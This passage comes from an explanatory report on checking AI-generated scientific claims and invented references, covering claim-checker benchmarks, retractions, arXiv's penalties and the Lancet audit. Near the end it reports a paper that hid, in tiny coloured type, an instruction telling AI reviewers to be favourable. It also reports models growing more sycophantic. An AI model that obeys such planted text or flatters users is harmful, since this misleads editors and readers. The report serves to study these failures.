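Checkers still handle tables and figures poorly. Deng and colleagues report that models designed to read tables scored barely above chance on SciTab, a dataset of claims about tables in scientific papers. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *SciClaimEval* that every model they tested had particular trouble checking claims against figures, and that the best system did much worse than people. In the alcohol example, the risk for each type of cancer might appear only in a chart.

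### Outdated and withdrawn studies

A study can be relevant and well linked and still mislead, because later research has overturned it. Deng and colleagues reprint results from a system that answers health questions using only papers published since a given year:

| Papers since | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 64.2% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| 2005 | 68.1% | 56.5% | 52.0% |
| 2015 | 61.1% | 56.0% | 53.9% |
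| 2020 | 59.7% | 60.3% | 58.7% |

F1 can be lower than both precision and recall here, presumably because each is an average over several possible answers. F1 was highest with only the newest papers, but precision was highest with papers going back to 2005, so a strict cut-off seems to discard older studies that are still right. Deng and colleagues propose keeping some older evidence and giving it less weight. But the weight shouldn't depend on date alone, because a small new trial would then outweigh a large one from ten years ago.

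Retractions are a separate problem because they can affect recent papers too. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) mention in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that an investigation of paper mills at Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, had led to more than 11,300 retractions by 2024. Retracted papers usually stay online and other authors go on citing them, so a checker has to look up the current status of every paper it uses. This is fairly easy to build because Crossref distributes Retraction Watch's database for free. Corrections are harder to handle because a correction may change a single number, and the checker needs to know which of its passages contained that number.

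### Conflicting studies and missing evidence

For years, researchers have wanted checkers to weigh studies against each other. *Overview and Insights from the SciVer Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (2021), a report on a competition with 14 entries, listed giving more weight to stronger and more credible sources as a next step. Deng and colleagues suggest using peer review, citation counts, the journal's reputation, the availability of data and whether anyone has replicated the result. These signs are useful, but they are fallible because journals have retracted widely cited papers.

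Current systems use much simpler rules. The system by Vinod and Erk starts from one document that the user supplies. A small model called MiniCheck estimates how likely the closest passage is to support each atomic fact. The system counts a fact as supported if the estimate is 80% or more, and as refuted if it is 25% or less. It searches the web only for facts in between, and only on sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization (WHO). If the results conflict with the user's document, it answers "not enough information".

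On 1,000 medical claims with three possible verdicts, this system reached an average F1 of 73.7%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The better reasons to use the system are that it searches the web for only a minority of facts and lets users control which sites it uses.

The 25% rule is risky because MiniCheck measures only support. A fact that the document never mentions should also get a low score, and the system would then call it refuted without searching for it. The language model that gives the final verdict reads the whole document and may correct some of these mistakes. The rule for conflicts is cautious but crude, because a WHO guideline based on dozens of trials and a single abstract that disagrees with it would cancel each other out.

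Too much caution also makes a checker less accurate. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* tested small models on 2,035 biomedical claims. The best, Qwen3 8B, had an average F1 of 0.79. The researchers then added a second checker of a different design and changed the verdict to "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed. F1 fell to 0.74 because the rule corrected 11 of Qwen3's mistakes but overturned 133 of its correct verdicts.

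The second checker was very weak, with an F1 of 0.32, so a better one might have helped. Even so, the two checkers agreed on 31% of the claims, and they were right about 91% of those. Developers could use agreement to mark the most reliable verdicts and leave the others as they are.

A checker should probably divide "insufficient evidence" into more than one verdict. CliniFact, one of the two sources of claims in that study, labels 383 claims "inconclusive", but the researchers left them out because their system had no such verdict. Patients would want to know whether nobody has studied a treatment or whether several trials have had conflicting results, because they might reasonably wait for the first trial of an unstudied treatment but give up on one with conflicting results.

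### From the claim to the passage

Rasheed and colleagues argue that tracing claims to their evidence will be the main bottleneck as research reports become cheap to generate. They want research agents to store a graph with a node for every source excerpt, reasoning step and claim. Each link in the graph records whether one node supports, contradicts or refines another. They propose four measures of how easy a report is to audit:

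| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations in which the source supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts among the retrieved sources that the system reports |
| Audit effort | Average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

They illustrate the measures with an agent that has four sources and makes three claims about retrieval-augmented generation, including that it is the best choice for all factual tasks. If the agent goes straight from sources to claims, only one claim has a complete path (coverage 0.33), one citation in four supports its claim (soundness 0.25), and none of the conflicts appear in the report (transparency 0). An agent that records its reasoning scores 1 on all three measures. These numbers are illustrative,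 not experimental results.

Contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. A checker that found only the thyroid study would have no conflicts to report, so this measure could not show that anything was wrong. The measure is useful only alongside a test of whether the search finds studies on both sides.

Rasheed and colleagues also argue that search by similarity inherently cannot represent conflict. Two papers that disagree about whether a treatment works mention the same things, so the search treats them as nearly the same. This is a good argument for ranking papers as Deng and colleagues did. It is a less convincing explanation of why conflicts disappear from the final report, since a model that reads both papers can detect the disagreement.

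Several groups are building such links. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) presents a claim checker that is accountable for each source it uses, in response to systems that invent citations and connect claims only loosely to evidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that once a pipeline by Tan and colleagues is publicly available, it could replace general web search in SciFactCheck. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) describes a method that requires an agent to show what supports each claim while it is still drafting, when the authors can easily change the wording or find better evidence.

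Systems that carry out research themselves often come without the records needed to check their work. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the developers of 24 such systems had published. They found code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% had a reported method for checking whether a result was new.

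Existing test sets each cover only some of a checker's parts. SciFact-Open tests search and verdicts on abstracts, SciClaimEval tests the use of tables and figures, and ReFACT tests whether a model can locate an error. Testing everything in the alcohol example would require experts to label the relevant passages, the status and strength of each study, and the verdict. With labels for each step, a developer could also tell whether a wrong verdict came from the search or from the weighing of evidence.

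### What proof checkers can and cannot certify

Mathematics already has checkers that are far more reliable than any of these. One is Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A small core program checks each step the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Ding and colleagues consider this the purest form of verification because the result does not depend on a model's judgment.

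This also makes Lean useful for training models to write proofs. A model can attempt a theorem many times while Lean rejects the failures. Ding and colleagues list several systems that work this way with a proof assistant, including DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina-Prover. Readers can rely on a proof that Lean accepts even if they can't follow it.

However, Lean certifies only the formal statement, not what people write about it. Suppose Lean accepts a proof that every even number from 4 to a billion is the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that the same holds for every even number above 2, with no upper limit. If a chatbot tells a student that this proof settles the conjecture, the chatbot is overclaiming, even though the proof is correct.

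The formal statement can also mean something different from what it seems to mean. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, defines any number divided by zero as zero because this simplifies many proofs. So 1/0 = 0 is a theorem in Lean, but model output that presented it as a discovery about ordinary arithmetic would be wrong. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal definitions with the explanation, which has the same difficulties as checking any other scientific text.

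Outside mathematics, a formal tool can confirm that a calculation is right or that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that drinkers get more cancer, because that depends on observations. Ding and colleagues rank formal proof as the highest kind of verification, followed by program tests, physical experiments, human judgement and a model's opinion. Even experiments need interpretation. Ding and colleagues mention a case in which researchers reported that an automated laboratory had made dozens of new compounds, and other researchers then questioned how it had identified them.

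### Limits that better engineering would not remove

A checker can use only the papers it can open. In the test described earlier, more than a third of the real papers that research agents cited were closed or behind a paywall. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used only open-access surveys for SciFactCheck. A company could buy access for its checker, but many readers would still be unable to open the passage that supports a verdict. The checker should at least report how many relevant papers it could not read, because a verdict of "insufficient evidence" means much less after reading 3 papers out of 30 than after reading all 30.

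On unsettled questions, where experts who have read the same studies disagree, the checker should describe the disagreement instead of choosing a side. It must still decide which positions are serious enough to mention, and a fringe view can look respectable if it gets as much space as the majority view.

Scientific consensus also changes. Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A checker that relied on the literature of 1980 would have rejected the correct explanation. Dating each verdict and repeating the check periodically would help, but a checker that follows the consensus will at first be wrong about any finding that overturns it. This seems acceptable for most readers, because most claims that contradict a well-supported consensus are false.

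The most worrying limit is that checkers may share the errors of the models they check. Suppose a model gets 10 claims in 100 wrong, and a checker usually catches 80% of errors. If it catches this model's errors at the same rate, 2 wrong claims remain. But if the model and the checker learned the same misconceptions from similar training text, and the checker catches only 20%, 8 remain, and readers will trust those claims more because they have passed a check.

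Rasheed and colleagues describe a version of this in research agents, where the component that reviews a report often sees only the evidence the writing component used. The reviewing component can confirm that the report matches this evidence but not that the evidence is complete. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work.

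Using a different model as the checker helps only if the two models make different mistakes. A separate search is probably better protection, because a source can correct a misconception that both models share. Some evidence also suggests that a checker can learn to recognize errors from more than one model. *HalluPeer* trained a detector on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted, and the detector's F1 changed by only 0.01 or 0.02 on average when Mistral or Llama inserted the errors instead. But all three models followed the same instructions about which kinds of error to insert, so the test does not measure how the detector would handle a mistake that none of them would recognize.

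## Who should check scientific content, and at what point?

Even a reliable checker helps only if someone runs it and acts on the result. In the earlier example, a chatbot claims that vitamin D tablets halve the risk of influenza. Suppose the paper it cites does not exist, and a researcher copies the claim and the reference into a review article, which appears on a preprint server and then in a journal. Indexing databases pick up the reference, and a press release repeats the claim. The table lists who could stop the error from spreading.

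| Who could check | Usual check in 2026 | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests of the model before release | Habits that affect every user | The error in this particular answer |
| Product | Search, and code that looks up references | Works that do not exist | Real works that do not support the sentence |
| Author | Reading the sources | Almost anything | Whatever the author takes on trust |
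| Preprint server | Automated flags and volunteer moderators | Obvious traces of unchecked AI text | Most invented references |
| Journal | Peer review, and sometimes reference software | Invented references, if it has the software | A false claim with a real reference |
| Indexing database | Matching references to known works | References without a match | Invented works that already have a record |
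| Press office or newsroom | Questions to the scientists | Exaggeration | Errors the scientists have not noticed |

### Before submission

Developers can remove an error for every user at once, and this seems to be working for invented references. Губайловский describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models change over time in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models almost never invent references. Three got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user, which could matter to a researcher who asks a chatbot to support something they already believe.

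AI products can also check citations automatically. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from AI search tools and found that the tools almost never invent one, because ordinary code rather than the model verifies every citation. The tools still copy small mistakes from the index they search and cite real papers for claims those papers do not support.

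Authors are in the best position to check, since they know which passages came from a model and can open the sources, but they don't always do so. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that two researchers published in September 2025 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references, which they did not check. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The researchers had also used AI to generate a figure, against the journal's rules, and *PNAS* retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026.

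Each PubMed identifier points to exactly one record, so ordinary reference software could have produced the reference list without a language model. The list presumably started as a set of real papers and ended up containing invented ones. Comparing the finished list with the identifiers would have revealed the invented references in minutes.

### Preprint servers and journals

In May 2026, arXiv clarified what happens to authors who skip such checks. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty in posts that FlowingData (2026) reproduces. Everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however they produced the text. CERN Courier (2026) gives the details:

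- **Trigger.** The server needs "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in real numbers.
- **Detection.** An algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers that it missed.
- **Penalty.** Authors face a year's suspension. Some must then submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before the restriction ends.
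- **Co-authors.** They usually share the blame if they agreed to the paper. In a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and punish the person responsible.

The penalty may deter carelessness, but only if arXiv finds the invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in the rejected papers, although moderators do not systematically check reference lists. An estimated 78.8% of invented references still passed moderation. These figures predate the announcement, so they do not show whether the penalty works. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) praised the rule but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's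 scientific director, told CERN Courier that tools are available but soon go out of date, because AI changes and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

Peer review catches few of the invented references that preprint moderators miss. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication. Rates were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between. Conferences have the same problem. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that reference lists have grown too long for reviewers to check by hand, and describes CiteAudit, an open tool meant to check them automatically.

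Publishers have responded at different speeds. According to 李 and 梅, a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said they already check references automatically and had not found an invented one in any paper they had published. *NEJM* and *JAMA* said they also have tools for this. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with suspicious references to their authors, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are affected. PLOS was still "exploring options". These are the publishers' own descriptions, and none included an error rate.

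Despite the Taylor & Francis policy, one of the publisher's journals ran an editorial on academic freedom in May 2026, written by the journal's own editors, with serious reference errors. At least nine of the 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher retracted the editorial on 12 November, after the editors' answers failed to resolve the concerns.

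### After publication

Readers often find fake references that journals miss. A hospital librarian in England became suspicious when she could not find two recent articles for a colleague, and 12 of the 14 references in the paper that cited them turned out not to exist. An ecologist trying to look up a study on rewilding prompted the investigation described in Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026), about two years after the book came out in 2024.

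Journals do not always correct a paper after someone finds a fake reference in it. In November 2025, a journal owned by Springer Nature published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article by a cofounder of Retraction Watch. The journal had not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). In the *Lancet* audit by Topaz's team, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Many publishers probably did not know about the references until the audit, and Topaz told ThePrint that most people assume someone is checking.

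Indexing databases can make an invented work look real. Google Scholar creates a record for a work that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of the work. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one such record to papers dated 2019 and 2021, so the problem predates ChatGPT. A researcher who looks up the vitamin D paper may find an entry for it and conclude that it exists.

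The audits of papers do not cover press releases or news. Zhao and colleagues expect the same errors to be more common in journalism and government reports, because factual claims have no equivalent of a citation index. A press officer can ask the researcher whether vitamin D really halves the risk, but a researcher who believed the chatbot will probably say yes. A reporter who calls an outside expert is more likely to catch the error. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that if AI is right often enough, people might stop checking.

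### The arithmetic of false alarms

Software can look up references far faster than people can, but invented ones are rare enough that even a good program will mostly flag real ones. Topaz's team found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. Suppose a program catches every invented reference and wrongly flags only one real reference in a thousand:

- False alarms: (97,100,000 − 4,046) × 0.001 ≈ 97,000
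- Share of flags that are correct: 4,046 / (4,046 + 97,000) ≈ 4%

An editor who trusted this program would wrongly treat 24 real references as invented for every invented one it flagged. A second stage can search for the flagged references in other databases. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the invented references, about 970 false alarms remain, and 81% of the remaining flags are correct. People then have to check roughly 5,000 references, which takes about 420 hours at five minutes each, compared with 8,400 hours for all the first-stage flags.

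A real second stage may clear fewer references, because databases tend to have the same gaps. An article in a small Portuguese journal that is missing from one index is more likely to be missing from the next. Some references are also hard to classify. Nature (2026) describes one whose title resembled that of a real preprint from 2021. The reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A program has to classify this as either an invented paper or a badly garbled reference to a real one.

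Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the audit. If the 91% precision mentioned earlier holds for all the references his team flagged, the system raised only about one false alarm for every 270,000 real references. Filters that strict probably let some invented references through.

Matching errors are common in similar work. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) used a program to screen 8.7 million references from arXiv submissions for journals suspected of publishing almost anything for a fee. The program compared only names, so 19.6% of the references that first received its strict "predatory" label had been matched to evidence about an unrelated venue. A journal that acted on those first labels would have wrongly accused many researchers of citing a disreputable source.

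Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers were invented in August 2025. At that rate, about 73% of the flags raised by the program that wrongly flags one real reference in a thousand would be correct, instead of 4%. But it would still flag at least one reference in about 5% of papers that have 51 references, all of them real. That is tolerable if the journal asks the author for a link, which takes a minute or two, but unacceptable if a flag leads straight to a rejection or a ban.

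### What the *Lancet* audit recommends

Topaz's team makes four recommendations, which CIDRAP and Retraction Watch both report:

1. Publishers should check references automatically when a manuscript arrives, before peer review.
2. Indexing services should add information about reference integrity to each paper's record, so that warnings reach later users.
3. Research integrity databases should track invented references as a separate category.
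4. Publishers should screen papers they have already published, and correct or retract those whose conclusions an invented reference compromises.

Topaz told 林 that checking references before publication is the most urgent step. The technology exists, and the obstacles are money and publishers' established routines. References are also easiest to fix at this stage, because the author is still available and nobody else has cited the paper. But these checks would not fix references already in print.

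The fourth recommendation is the hardest, Topaz said, because checking millions of old papers is expensive, no institution wants to be responsible for it, and researchers gain little from revisiting published work. Better models will not solve these problems. Review articles would be a reasonable place to start, because clinical guidelines draw on them. The second recommendation could do harm if services attach warnings before a person has confirmed them, since a false alarm about an author's work would then spread from one database to another.

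### Who is to blame, and how much?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two *JAMA* journals, argue in a commentary on the audit that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. They think this might make other authors check more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision to retract should depend on the reference's role in the paper. Topaz agrees, and thinks a correction is often enough when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. He considers many of these cases honest mistakes.

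Resnik's rule seems better for readers. If the nonexistent trial is the only support for a review's advice to take vitamin D, the advice has to be removed. If the invented reference supports a background sentence about how common influenza is, retracting the review would also remove sound evidence. Bauchner and Rivara may be right about deterrence, but nobody seems to have tested it. They do make one strong point, that an author cannot have read a paper that does not exist, so any invented reference gives the editor good reason to check the rest of the list and the sentences that depend on it.

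Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, said that misconduct requires intent and that universities, not journals, decide whether it occurred. Universities can be strict. 李 and 梅 report that after a journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong over invented references, the corresponding author, a professor, gave up his post as associate dean, and the first author, a doctoral student, faced disciplinary proceedings.

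Severe penalties will mostly affect newcomers. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 27% to 73% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, depending on the archive. This could be a reason for leniency, because these authors know the literature less well and have less help. But their output has also grown faster than that of others since 2023, so not penalising them would let the number of invented references grow. A warning for a first offence and suspension for a second would address both concerns better than arXiv's one-strike rule.

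Most of this dispute leaves out developers, although they could prevent many of the errors. Hosseini and Resnik argue that hallucination is inseparable from how language models work. If so, it is unreasonable to expect a model that never errs, but a product advertised for formatting references should still look them up. Zhao and colleagues describe invented references as a problem of the whole system, not only of careless individuals. Authors should be responsible for what they publish, since nobody else can check all of it. Predictable failures in advertised tasks should be the developers' responsibility, because one fix protects every user, including patients who have no editor to catch errors.

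### Who carries the cost?

Language models help people who write in a second language, so indiscriminate restrictions on AI text would harm them most. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated from changes in vocabulary that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of LLM use by the end of 2025. Monnerat (2026), in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, reports that the study's figure for that year was 37% in countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% elsewhere. Kobak was not surprised, because researchers use models to translate and correct grammar. Andrew Gray of University College London warns in 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, that detection tools cannot distinguish polished text from fully generated text.

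Reference checks are fairer in this respect, because it doesn't matter who or what wrote the sentence. But authors who cite journals in other languages will get more false alarms if databases cover those journals poorly. Journals could reduce the burden on these authors by accepting a link or a scan of the first page as proof that a source exists.

Small journals may have no staff to handle any of this. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to tell scholars that a hallucinated citation involved their work. Few editors will have time for that. ArXiv depends on volunteer moderators, and Sigurðsson says the growing number of suspect papers is a major strain on them.

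A shared service would spare each journal from building its own checker. Much of it already exists in Crossref, a non-profit that publishers fund mainly through membership and registration fees. Crossref's open records are useful even when a paper is behind a paywall. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching reference lists for works credited to both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", which are common placeholder names. One of the articles was paywalled, but Crossref had its references.

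It seems fair for publishers to pay in proportion to their size for checking whether references exist. Topaz says that invented references are concentrated in large open-access journals, whose publishers can presumably afford it better than a university department that runs a single journal. Small journals could then have their references checked for free.

Open full text is a harder case because publishers would lose subscription income while others would get most of the benefit. Public research funders have the best reason to pay, since they paid for much of the research. AI companies should arguably contribute too, because they train models on open papers and their products create some of the checking work. But they should not control the service, because it would also measure their products' errors.

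### A clean reference list is not a correct paper

If the chatbot had cited a real trial of vitamin D that found no benefit, the reference would have passed the product's lookup, arXiv's algorithm and the journal's software, and the false claim would have reached the public with a working link. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that researchers are far from being able to detect such inaccurate citations.

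Trying to avoid one kind of error may also lead to more of another. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems write 36 academic documents. Strict citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while free prompts more often produced unsupported claims. The study is small, but a reference checker cannot check a claim that has no reference. An author who responds to reference screening by asking for fewer citations could therefore end up with a text that passes more easily but is no more accurate.

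Authors also seem to use models most in the sections where overclaims are most likely. Kobak estimated that authors used models for 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections, where they interpret their results, and 32% in methods sections. Software that checks only the reference list would miss any overclaims in those paragraphs.

Journals could have a language model read the whole manuscript, but authors can interfere with its review. A paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* contained an instruction for any AI reviewer to be favourable, hidden in tiny type the same colour as a graph. The publisher retracted the paper after the instruction came to light, according to Retraction Watch.

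A simpler step would be to ask authors to submit each main claim in the abstract together with the passage that supports it, either from the results or from a cited paper. A reviewer could check ten such pairs much faster than fifty references, and would see at once that the vitamin D trial had found no benefit.
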